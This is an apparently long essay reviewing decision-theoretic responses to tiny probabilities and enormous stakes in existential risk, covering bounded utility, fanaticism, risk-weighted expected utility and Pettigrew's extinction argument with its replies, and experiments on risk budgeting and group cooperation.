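Goetz suggested the game might show that maximising expected utility is wrong. One commenter thought people refuse the cards because they imagine utility as something like money, which is worth less the more you have. This is a fair point, because "double your utility" means, by definition, a benefit worth an almost 50% risk of death. But this gives no rule for when to stop taking cards. Some people accept such reasoning. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, said he would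 take a similar gamble with the whole Earth.

The St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713, is a much older problem of this kind. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. You get $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected prize, because the prize doubles each time its probability halves. The expected prize is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Part of the reason is that a real bank has limited money, and if it had only $1 million to pay out, the expected prize would be about $11.

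In the following decades, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money less as they get more of it. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth only $2. But this solves the paradox only for these prizes. If the prizes grew fast enough for their utility to double each time, the expected utility would be infinite again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Lifespan Dilemma" uses a series of trades instead, building on an argument by Wei Dai (LessWrong, *Lifespan Dilemma*). In the thought experiment, you will probably live for 10^(10^10) years, and someone offers to make that lifespan vastly longer in return for slightly lowering your chance of getting it. If longer lives keep adding enough utility, you should accept this offer and each one that follows. If each trade cuts your chance by one part in a million, about 2.3 billion trades will reduce it to 1 in 10^1000.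 You will then almost certainly die at once, even though each trade looked like an excellent deal.

LessWrong suggests either rejecting expected utility maximisation or using a bounded utility function. A bounded function puts a ceiling on utility, which blocks all three problems. In the St Petersburg game, expected utility can't exceed the ceiling, so there is a limit to what you should pay. In the card game, the being can't keep doubling your utility for ever. In the Lifespan Dilemma, you eventually get so close to the ceiling that a longer life isn't worth even a one-in-a-million cut in your chances.

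A ceiling on utility also limits the total risk an agent will take. If death has a utility of 0 and the agent accepts only trades that raise expected utility, its chance of survival will never fall below its starting expected utility divided by the ceiling. Suppose you have an 80% chance of the original long life, and that life has half the highest possible utility. Your starting expected utility is 40% of the ceiling, so your chance of survival will stay above 40% however many trades you make.

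This limit is reassuring only if your utility is already fairly close to the maximum. If the maximum is ten times your present utility, you should keep drawing cards until you have four stars, and you have a 52% chance of dying first. But if you already have more than five-sixths of the maximum, you should refuse the first card. The average American in Jones's growth model with a curvature of 2 should therefore refuse it, since they have six-sevenths of the maximum.

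Bounded utility can also be defended without appealing to these problems. If a gamble had infinite expected utility, even a tiny chance of it would be better than any certain prize, which violates continuity. The mathematician Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's full set of axioms allows only bounded utility. An agent who accepts those axioms can therefore never receive the endless doublings that the card game promises. But an agent whose utility is near its upper bound will hardly care whether a very good outcome becomes vastly better.

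### Possible selves and other people

Goetz also thought that maximising expected utility commits people to average utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the average utility of the people in it. In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* (2009), he argued that an expectation averages over an agent's possible future selves in the same way that average utilitarianism averages over different people. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between a certain utility of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. An average utilitarian is likewise indifferent between two people having 5 each and one having 10 while the other has 0. Goetz concluded that people should either accept average utilitarianism or stop defining rationality as maximising an expectation.

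Goetz's example is about two friends in a nursing home, Betty and Veronica. Every day you have one balloon to give to one of them. Both like balloons, but Veronica likes them slightly more, and neither remembers who got the last one. If you maximise their average utility, you will give every balloon to Veronica. Goetz thought that anyone who finds this unfair should also have doubts about expected utility.

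Wei Dai made the main objection. Independence, applied to groups of people, means that if one group is better off than another, it must still be better off after we add the same people to both. This already rules out any concern for equality. Suppose you prefer the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off, so you prefer two people with utilities of 5 and 5 to two with 9 and 10. If we add a third person with a utility of 10 to each pair, the gap becomes 5 in the first group and 1 in the second, so your preference reverses. Independence for groups therefore assumes much of what Goetz wanted to prove.

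Another commenter replied that the axiom does the same thing in the original theorem, because it rules out a person wanting to even out their own possible futures. But only one of a person's possible futures will happen, whereas Betty and Veronica both exist, and one of them goes without balloons. A person can therefore consistently accept independence for gambles and reject it for the distribution of goods between people. The economists John Harsanyi, Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen had debated this question long before Goetz raised it.

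The theorem also allows you to value equality within each outcome. You could judge a year by multiplying the number of balloons Betty receives by the number Veronica receives, which would lead you to share them equally. You would still be maximising expected utility, but you wouldn't be a utilitarian of any kind.

Even if Goetz were right to rule out equality, his argument couldn't establish average utilitarianism over total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility. The two theories rank outcomes the same way whenever the number of people is fixed, as it is in all his comparisons, but they can differ sharply on extinction. A thousand more generations with lives as good as ours would multiply the total many times over but leave the average unchanged. This gives total utilitarians, but not average utilitarians, a strong reason to protect those generations.

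## Alternatives to maximising and what they say about extinction

A ceiling on utility would stop a maximiser from drawing cards until it died. But many people who want to prevent extinction believe that each future life matters as much as the one before it, however many there are. On that view value has no ceiling, and maximising expected value leads to fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of any modest one.

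### Fanatical, timid or intransitive

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 choosing between two charities. One would use the money to hand out malaria bed nets and would certainly save a life. The other studies how to run human-like minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, and has a minuscule chance of creating a vast number of happy lives. If the chance is 1 in 10^100 and the number of lives is 10^101, the research has an expected value of 10 lives, so a maximiser funds it. Even if the nets would save a billion people, the research would have a higher expected value if it had the same chance of creating 10^110 lives.

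Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong but accepts it, because he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse. He also distrusts our instincts about small probabilities. Studies have found that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance, and that some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a fair reason to doubt our instincts about small probabilities, but they don't support fanaticism in particular, since our instincts about 10^101 lives are probably no better.

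Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. They imagine a devil who offers a series of trades, like those in the Lifespan Dilemma, each exchanging what you have for a larger but slightly less likely good. If a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, the devil can make every trade an improvement. If "better than" is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed good you started with, however small its chance of success, which is fanaticism.

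So every theory must be fanatical (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"), timid, or intransitive. If it is timid, then at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. If it is intransitive, its followers are open to the kind of money pump that cost the professor $60.

A fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good that is certain. Besides leading to odd choices, fanaticism also affects people who doubt that value is unlimited. If you think there is only a 1% chance that value is unlimited, and you maximise expected value across the theories you find possible, you will still act like a fanatic, because 1% of an unlimited amount is unlimited.

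### The price of a ceiling

Bounded utility is the most natural form of timidity, and a raffle that Beckstead and Thomas describe shows one of its drawbacks. You have a 10% chance of winning, and if you win, a machine saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 lives instead, but in one win out of a hundred it will fail and save only 999. That is surely an improvement. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine fails, and so on. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives when it works and none when it fails. A timid theory can imply that you should have kept the original machine, even though every step looked like an improvement.

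A ceiling can also make your choices depend on people you will never affect. The donor whose utility for *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 10) preferred saving one person for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Now suppose that the ceiling applies to all lives everywhere, and that a distant galaxy contains a million happy people. Near a million, the function is almost a straight line over the next thousand lives, so the 1% chance is now worth about ten times as much as the certain life, and the donor should switch charities because of people in another galaxy. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor might have to find out how many ancient Egyptians lived good lives before choosing between bed nets and research.

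His other complaint is that timid theories treat the same gamble differently at different scales. With a utility of *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), the donor prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives to saving one for certain, but prefers saving a billion for certain to a 1% chance of saving a trillion. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reply that people can reasonably become more cautious as the stakes rise. That seems right to me as a description of ordinary caution, and it makes this the easiest of the three drawbacks to accept.

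Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds a different weakness in the argument from distant lives, which assumes that people we can't affect should make no difference to our choices. Russell argues that in its general form this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism too, so fanatics can use only a restricted version of it. On the other side, Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy all our intuitions against fanaticism without giving up a very plausible principle, such as that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. But he needs more contentious assumptions to argue for fanaticism itself, and even those support only a weak form of it.

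A limit on how bad outcomes can be is harder to defend than a limit on how good they can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that many years of misery ever make further years of it less bad. Someone who agrees might accept an upper limit on utility but no lower one, and would then be fanatical about avoiding terrible futures.

Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) rejects the need to choose between maximising expected value and its formal alternatives. It treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. This is sensible advice for someone bargaining with the devil, but it is less useful for extinction, where the values may really be huge and people still have to choose.

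### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to be timid is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero and maximise expected value with what remains. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. The best argument for it is that it blocks fanaticism directly and leaves ordinary decisions almost unchanged.

The threshold is hard to choose. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000, and Monton puts it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold implies that the makers of the atomic bomb should have ignored a three-in-a-million chance of burning up the atmosphere, while Monton's implies that they should have given it full weight.

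The rule also depends on how finely you describe the possible outcomes. Suppose you have a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so if you list them separately, following the rule means ignoring them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking the outcomes and ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. But anyone who follows their version still ignores the worst one-in-a-million outcomes, whatever they are.

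Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), objects that people who ignore probabilities below a threshold violate independence and can lose money for nothing. Suppose your threshold is one in a million. For $1, you can buy a plan that, if a coin lands heads, pays you $5 but carries a 1.5-in-a-million risk of death. Before the toss, the risk is only 0.75 in a million, so you ignore it and buy the plan. If the coin lands heads, the risk rises above your threshold, and you pay another $1 to cancel.

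Repetition makes the rule even more dangerous. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a million will accept a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe for any benefit, however small. If people take such a risk a million times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. The same rule can stop people from preventing extinction. If each of ten million donors has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, together they would have about a 1% chance of averting it, but each treats their own chance as zero and keeps the money.

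### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which she set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), ignores nothing. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If there are only two outcomes, the formula is

value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

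where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* is the agent's risk function. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is averse to risk, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future has a 90% chance of being worth +100 and a 10% chance of being worth −500. The future's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = +40, so a maximiser wants humanity to survive. A risk-averse agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values the same future at −500 + 0.81 × 600 = −14 and so prefers extinction, even though the two agents agree about every probability and about how good or bad each outcome would be.

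Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, supports Buchak's theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At the other, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Under expected utility theory, she should go to the second reserve, but choosing the first seems rational. Buchak's theory allows this choice and, for the same reason, the usual Allais choices.

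In return, the agent has to give up the independence axiom, which risks exposing it to money pumps. Risk-weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism either. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance gets the weight of a one-in-a-trillion chance, so a prize a million times larger makes up for the lower weight.

### Pettigrew's challenge

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. He asks what a risk-averse longtermist should do with a large donation. Giving it to one fund would reduce the chance of extinction in the next century by 1 in 100,000, and giving it to another, which works for a painless end to humanity, would raise that chance by the same amount. Either way, the chances of the other futures change in proportion.

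The table gives his assumptions, in years of extremely happy human life, and the weight each future gets when *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Early extinction | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

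A maximiser cares mostly about the happy future, because it is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, and values the first fund's work at about a billion happy years. The risk-averse donor gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, and so prefers the second fund. On these numbers, the second fund ranks higher once the exponent passes about 1.41. That isn't extreme risk aversion, since with an exponent of 1.5 Sheila would value an even chance of seeing 100 species about as much as seeing 35 for certain, and Buchak considers attitudes equivalent to exponents of up to about 2.6 reasonable.

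Pettigrew then argues that donors who don't mind risk should make the same choice. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone whose choice might harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious of those people. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

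He doesn't recommend any of this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and that many readers will instead reject one of the premises, such as that pleasure and pain can be added up. The result holds under some changes to his assumptions, including any change in the initial probability of extinction, but not under others. A donor with an exponent of 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction if art and science made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, or if the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten million. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a hundred.

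### Replies to Pettigrew

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) replies to Pettigrew's paper and appeared alongside it in *The Monist*. Its most practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. For any given cut in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever your attitude to risk. In the example with +100 and −500, reducing the chance of the bad future from 10% to 5% raises the risk-averse value of survival from −14 to +41.5. Even a reduction to 8.7% would make survival as good as extinction.

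Pettigrew anticipated part of this. If one fund can spend some of its money on improving the future, so can the other, and a donor with an exponent of 1.7 may still prefer the second fund. But this reply compares only his two funds, and a donor could instead give everything to preventing dictatorship or war. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity would ever end voluntarily. Any real attempt to end humanity would probably involve violence, and if the attempt failed, the survivors might face the kind of future the risk-averse donor fears.

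They offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case, which is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious injury without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

Future people's attitudes are an even less reliable guide, because our choices affect which attitudes they will have. Suppose that if you have a child now, the child will grow up to be cautious and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. If you wait, you will have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied but will love taking risks. Whichever child you have, you will have chosen wrongly by that child's standards, because caution favours waiting and a love of risk favours having a child now.

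Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's risk attitudes even when we know who will exist. He imagines that you have to choose a lottery for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make the usual Allais choices.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |
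| F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F, which gives Afryea a million for certain and Beom-seok a chance of the larger prize. But on every ticket the two lotteries pay out the same amounts to different people. Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome before accounting for risk, so it treats E and F as equally good.

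To respect both people's wishes, you would have to work out what each lottery is worth to each person and then combine the results. That is impossible for extinction, because most of the people concerned will exist in only some of the outcomes, and a lottery has no overall value for someone who might never exist. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to other people only our attitude to risk, not the choice that follows from it. Mogensen seems right to answer that this would be a poor defence of E to two people who both wanted F. His objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's first conclusion, because donors who are themselves averse to risk can reach it without considering anyone else's attitudes.

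The last reply is that risk-weighting itself has strange implications. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets with a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so the risk-averse agent would rather both were empty. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for a 50% chance of technology that would let it prevent life on the other planet too, and then end itself either way. Waiting ought to be better, but it is worth −15.5, while ending now is worth −2. The agent therefore turns down a free chance to avoid the gamble on the other planet, because adding the possibility that both planets are empty reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia.

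### Caution about outcomes and caution about making a difference

Risk aversion can also strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Laura Duffy's *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?*, part of a 2023 series called CURVE by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared projects on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. The ranking of existential risk projects depended heavily on what donors wanted to avoid. These projects could do better if donors wanted to avoid the worst outcomes, but did worse if donors wanted to avoid spending money without making a difference. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly every attitude to risk that Duffy modelled.

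The two kinds of caution can lead to different choices. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and a project raises this by one in ten million. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the project saves 800 lives in expectation. Another project is certain to save 100.

| Attitude | Value of preventing extinction | Value of the certain project |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 800 lives | 100 lives |
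| Averse to bad outcomes | 1,440 lives | at most 100 lives |
| Averse to making no difference | 0.00008 lives | 100 lives |

Both cautious donors use *r*(*p*) = *p*². The first applies it to humanity's chance of survival. If that chance is 0.9, a small increase in it raises its square by about 1.8 times as much. The second applies it to the project's own chance of success, which is one in ten million, and its square is one in a hundred trillion.

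The second attitude is understandable, but it has little to do with making the world safer. If a thousand donors with independent projects all think this way, they may all choose the certain project even when they would together do far more good by trying to prevent extinction. The first attitude favours survival in this case only because extinction is the worst outcome, whereas Pettigrew's donor has the same attitude but fears an outcome worse than extinction.

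### Maximin and limited precaution

Maximin, the extreme form of caution about outcomes, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It is attractive when nobody knows the probabilities and a mistake would be irreversible.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard objection to maximin in 1975. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you should take the dull job, however safe the flight is. Maximin also often fails to choose between policies when extinction is at stake, because extinction is a possible outcome of nearly all of them.

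The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he would use maximin only when three conditions hold:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

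He also requires the dangers to be realistic, which keeps people from forbidding things because of far-fetched stories. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, because we have good statistics on plane crashes.

Goetz's example of physicists who risk the planet for better video game graphics fits the principle well, provided the danger is realistic and nobody can estimate its probability. Jones's AI does not fit, because it might double people's lifespans, a benefit most people would care about. The wartime bomb test doesn't fit either, since the scientists believed that losing the war would also be unacceptable. Gardiner's principle is therefore more reasonable than maximin, but it applies mainly to risks taken for small benefits. Many of the hardest decisions about extinction involve large benefits, or serious dangers whichever option is chosen.

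### Rules that leave some choices open

All these rules try to rank all or nearly all options. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) proposes a much weaker requirement, that rational people must never choose a stochastically dominated option but may otherwise choose as they like. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

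Alone, this doesn't tell you whether to prefer a certain gain of 1 or a 10% chance of 20. But you are also uncertain how much value there is in the rest of the world, and that uncertainty can settle the choice. Suppose the total value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve with fairly thick tails, and typically differs from its middle value by 1,000. Then the 10% chance of 20 gives you a better chance of reaching any given total than the certain 1 does, so you have to choose the gamble.

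The rule resembles expected value for moderate probabilities but not for tiny ones. To dominate a certain gain of 1, a 1% chance needs a prize of about 105, and a 0.2% chance needs about 693, whereas the expected-value thresholds are 100 and 500. If the chance is below about 0.1%, no prize is large enough, so you are free to refuse. This is the best argument for the rule, because it explains why we should follow expectations in ordinary cases without becoming fanatics.

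But it makes our duties depend on how uncertain we are about distant events, a complaint also made against ceilings. Wilkinson also uses such uncertainty against opponents of fanaticism. Suppose you would always take a certain gain of 1 over a 1% chance of gaining 110 if you knew the value of everything else. Since you don't know that value, the gamble dominates, so you should take it. Yet you know that, whatever the value turned out to be, learning it would make you wish you had chosen the certain gain. With greater uncertainty, the same happens for much smaller chances.

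Robust satisficing is designed for cases in which people disagree about the probabilities themselves. Decision-makers set a standard and choose the option that meets it under the widest range of assumptions, rather than the option that is best under one set of assumptions. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined this approach in *Tough Enough?* (2022), which discusses methods that RAND Corporation analysts developed for long-term planning.

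Suppose three models of a new technology give different figures for the risk of extinction under two policies.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Strict regulation | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

If the standard is a risk below 1%, strict regulation meets it in all three models and light regulation in only two, so the rule favours strict regulation. But if the models are equally likely to be right, the average risk is about 0.83% under strict regulation and 0.57% under light regulation. If the standard is 0.5%, the rule favours light regulation. The method guards against relying on one bad model, which is an advantage when estimates are poor. But Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether it implicitly relies on probabilities, because counting models makes sense only if each is worth counting. They also ask why anyone should settle for meeting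 a standard instead of looking for the most robust option.

### Would survival be more secure?

The next table applies five rules to two choices. In the first, people can gain 1 by taking a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and refusing carries no risk. The second is the future with a 90% chance of +100 and a 10% chance of −500. The stochastic dominance row assumes the same uncertainty about the rest of the world as before.

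| Rule | Take the one-in-a-million risk? | Survival or extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | if extinction is a loss below 1,000,000 | survival |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | always | survival |
| Risk-weighting with *p*² | if extinction is a loss below 500,000 | extinction |
| Maximin | never | extinction |
| Stochastic dominance | required below about 6,900, optional above | survival |

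Risk-weighting and maximin, the two rules that are strictest about the risk of extinction, would also rank extinction above a future that might go badly wrong. If the worst future were worth −50 instead of −500, survival would have a risk-weighted value of +71.5, so risk-weighting would favour it. Maximin would still favour extinction, as it does whenever any possible future is worse than nothing.

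People who fear miserable futures can still care about humanity's survival. *Ethical Analysis of Purported Risks and Disasters* proposes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. Preventing wars would often meet this condition, but a surveillance state that kept humanity alive by force might not.

Most of these rules also don't solve Goetz's long-run problem. If extinction is worth 0, risk-weighting with *p*² only halves the largest risk worth taking for a 1% gain, from 0.99% to about 0.50%. If people took the largest acceptable gamble each time, life would last about 202 gambles on average instead of 101. It would still end, because a fixed degree of caution doesn't make the accepted risks shrink over time.

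## Experiments on reasoning, cooperation and shared risk

A good decision rule helps little if people apply it badly, so it matters how people reason when they agree that humanity should survive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked American adults to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants knew the chance of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Their task was to minimise the chance that at least one of the three would happen.

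### Dividing a budget among several dangers

Humanity survives only if it survives every one of the disasters. If the risks are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because 0.09 × 0.40 is 3.6% and 0.04 × 0.80 is only 3.2%. The increase of five percentage points helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the increase of forty points only doubles the second.

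Each dollar should therefore go where it raises a survival chance by the largest proportion. Elga and colleagues divide the current chance of surviving each risk by the increase that spending the whole budget on that risk would produce, and call the result the risk's "complacency". The risk with the lowest complacency gets money first. Spending raises its complacency, and once this equals the next lowest, the two risks share whatever is left.

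The table gives an example. The last column uses a formula that Elga and colleagues fitted to their participants' answers.

| Risk | Chance of survival now | Increase from the whole budget | Complacency | Best share | Typical participant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 points | 1 | 62.5% | 32% |
| B | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | 37.5% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 15 points | 5.33 | nothing | 18% |

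A gets the first quarter of the budget, which raises its complacency to 1.25, and then A and B split the rest equally. This raises the chance of surviving all three risks from 8% to 16.9%. The typical participant would raise it to about 15.3%, and an even split would raise it to 14.4%. In this example, the typical participant gets about four-fifths of the possible benefit.

In the first experiment, 783 people each solved six such problems, drawn from a set of 120. They rightly gave more money to risks that were cheap to reduce, but took too little account of how likely humanity was to survive each one. According to the fitted formula, they gave cost about 80% of the weight it deserved and the likelihood of survival only about 27%. They also seemed to spread the money too evenly. However, that comparison appears to use the average answer to each problem, which would look more even than the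 individual answers if people disagreed about which risk to favour.

A second experiment tested whether participants had only found the arithmetic hard, but neither of two changes to the problems improved the answers. In one version, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster. In the other, 492 people saw that description plus the number by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which left them with little to calculate. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a question that checked whether they were following, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

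This is the most direct evidence for Goetz's first assumption. The participants shared a goal and knew every probability, and better reasoning alone would have made humanity safer in the scenario. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that nobody has to compare the projects one by one. That seems sensible, but they did not test it in their experiments.

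The participants were members of the public paid $3 for about 15 minutes' work, and the researchers recommend repeating the task with policymakers. The problems also used much lower survival chances than most people would give for real risks. When every risk is small, ignoring the survival chances makes little difference to the result. For example, suppose humanity has a 98% chance of surviving one danger and a 90% chance of surviving another, and the budget can raise either by one percentage point. Spending it on the first raises overall survival from 88.2% to 89.10%, while spending it on the second raises it to 89.18%.

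Spreading the money too evenly can still leave more risk than necessary. If the whole budget would remove 3 points of risk when spent on one danger, 1 on another and 0.2 on a third, an even split would remove about 1.4 points in total, less than half of what spending it all on the first danger would remove.

### Does intelligence help people cooperate?

Elga's participants each decided alone, but reasoning ability might have a different effect when people can gain at one another's expense, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied this by sorting people by intelligence score into higher and lower groups that were otherwise similar. Two days after taking the tests, participants played repeated games with others from their own group.

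In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players got 48 if they cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 2 in the current round, but the player could lose 23 in every later round if the other stopped cooperating for good. Against such a partner, a selfish player should cooperate whenever there is at least an 8% chance of another round.

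Higher intelligence had a large positive effect on long-run cooperation in games where players have to give up a gain now to avoid losses later. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected cooperation, but only for a while.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Proto and colleagues say a likely reason is that players sometimes forget to follow a strategy they understand. They cite an experiment by John Duncan and others in which people read out letters from one side of a screen until a sign told them to switch sides. People with lower intelligence scores ignored the sign more often, although they could state the rule correctly if asked. Similarly, a player might understand why cooperation pays and still take the extra 2.

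These results count against the worry that abler people will just be better at exploiting each other. But the players faced others of similar ability. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. This finding may apply better to rival governments, which study each other's abilities closely.

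Training in economic reasoning may have a different effect from intelligence. In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students put about 20% of their money into a shared fund, while other participants put in about 49%. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later found that economics students defected in about 60% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while other students defected in about 39%.

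Researchers still disagree about what this means. Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, or economics students may treat such games as a test of what they have learned. Outside the laboratory, Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left addressed envelopes containing cash in university classrooms. Economics students returned 56% of them, compared with 31% in other classes. The study was small and measured a different kind of behaviour, but it is a good reason not to infer much about character from games.

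### Missing a joint target

A group can also fail when everybody would gain by cooperating. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they hadn't contributed. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the condition.

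If everyone contributes a fair share of €20, each person keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each person expects to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Selfish maximisers should therefore give nothing when the risk is 10%. When it is 90%, each should contribute €20 if the other five do, since contributing nothing would leave an expected €4.

Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half of them reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game. Even selfish players had reason to contribute as long as the others did, but nobody could be sure they would. In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other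 how they felt and what they expected. The messages helped the more cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind, though committed free riders ignored them.

Barrett's theory implies that communication should be enough if everyone knows where the threshold is, but not if its position is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding.

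In some groups, the players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, or that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. A computerised spinning wheel determined the exact numbers at the end.

| What was uncertain | Average number of chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
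| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, a student whose nine partners each buy 15 chips can spend €6 on another 15 and avoid losing €15, which is a good deal even for a selfish player. Both failures happened because one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

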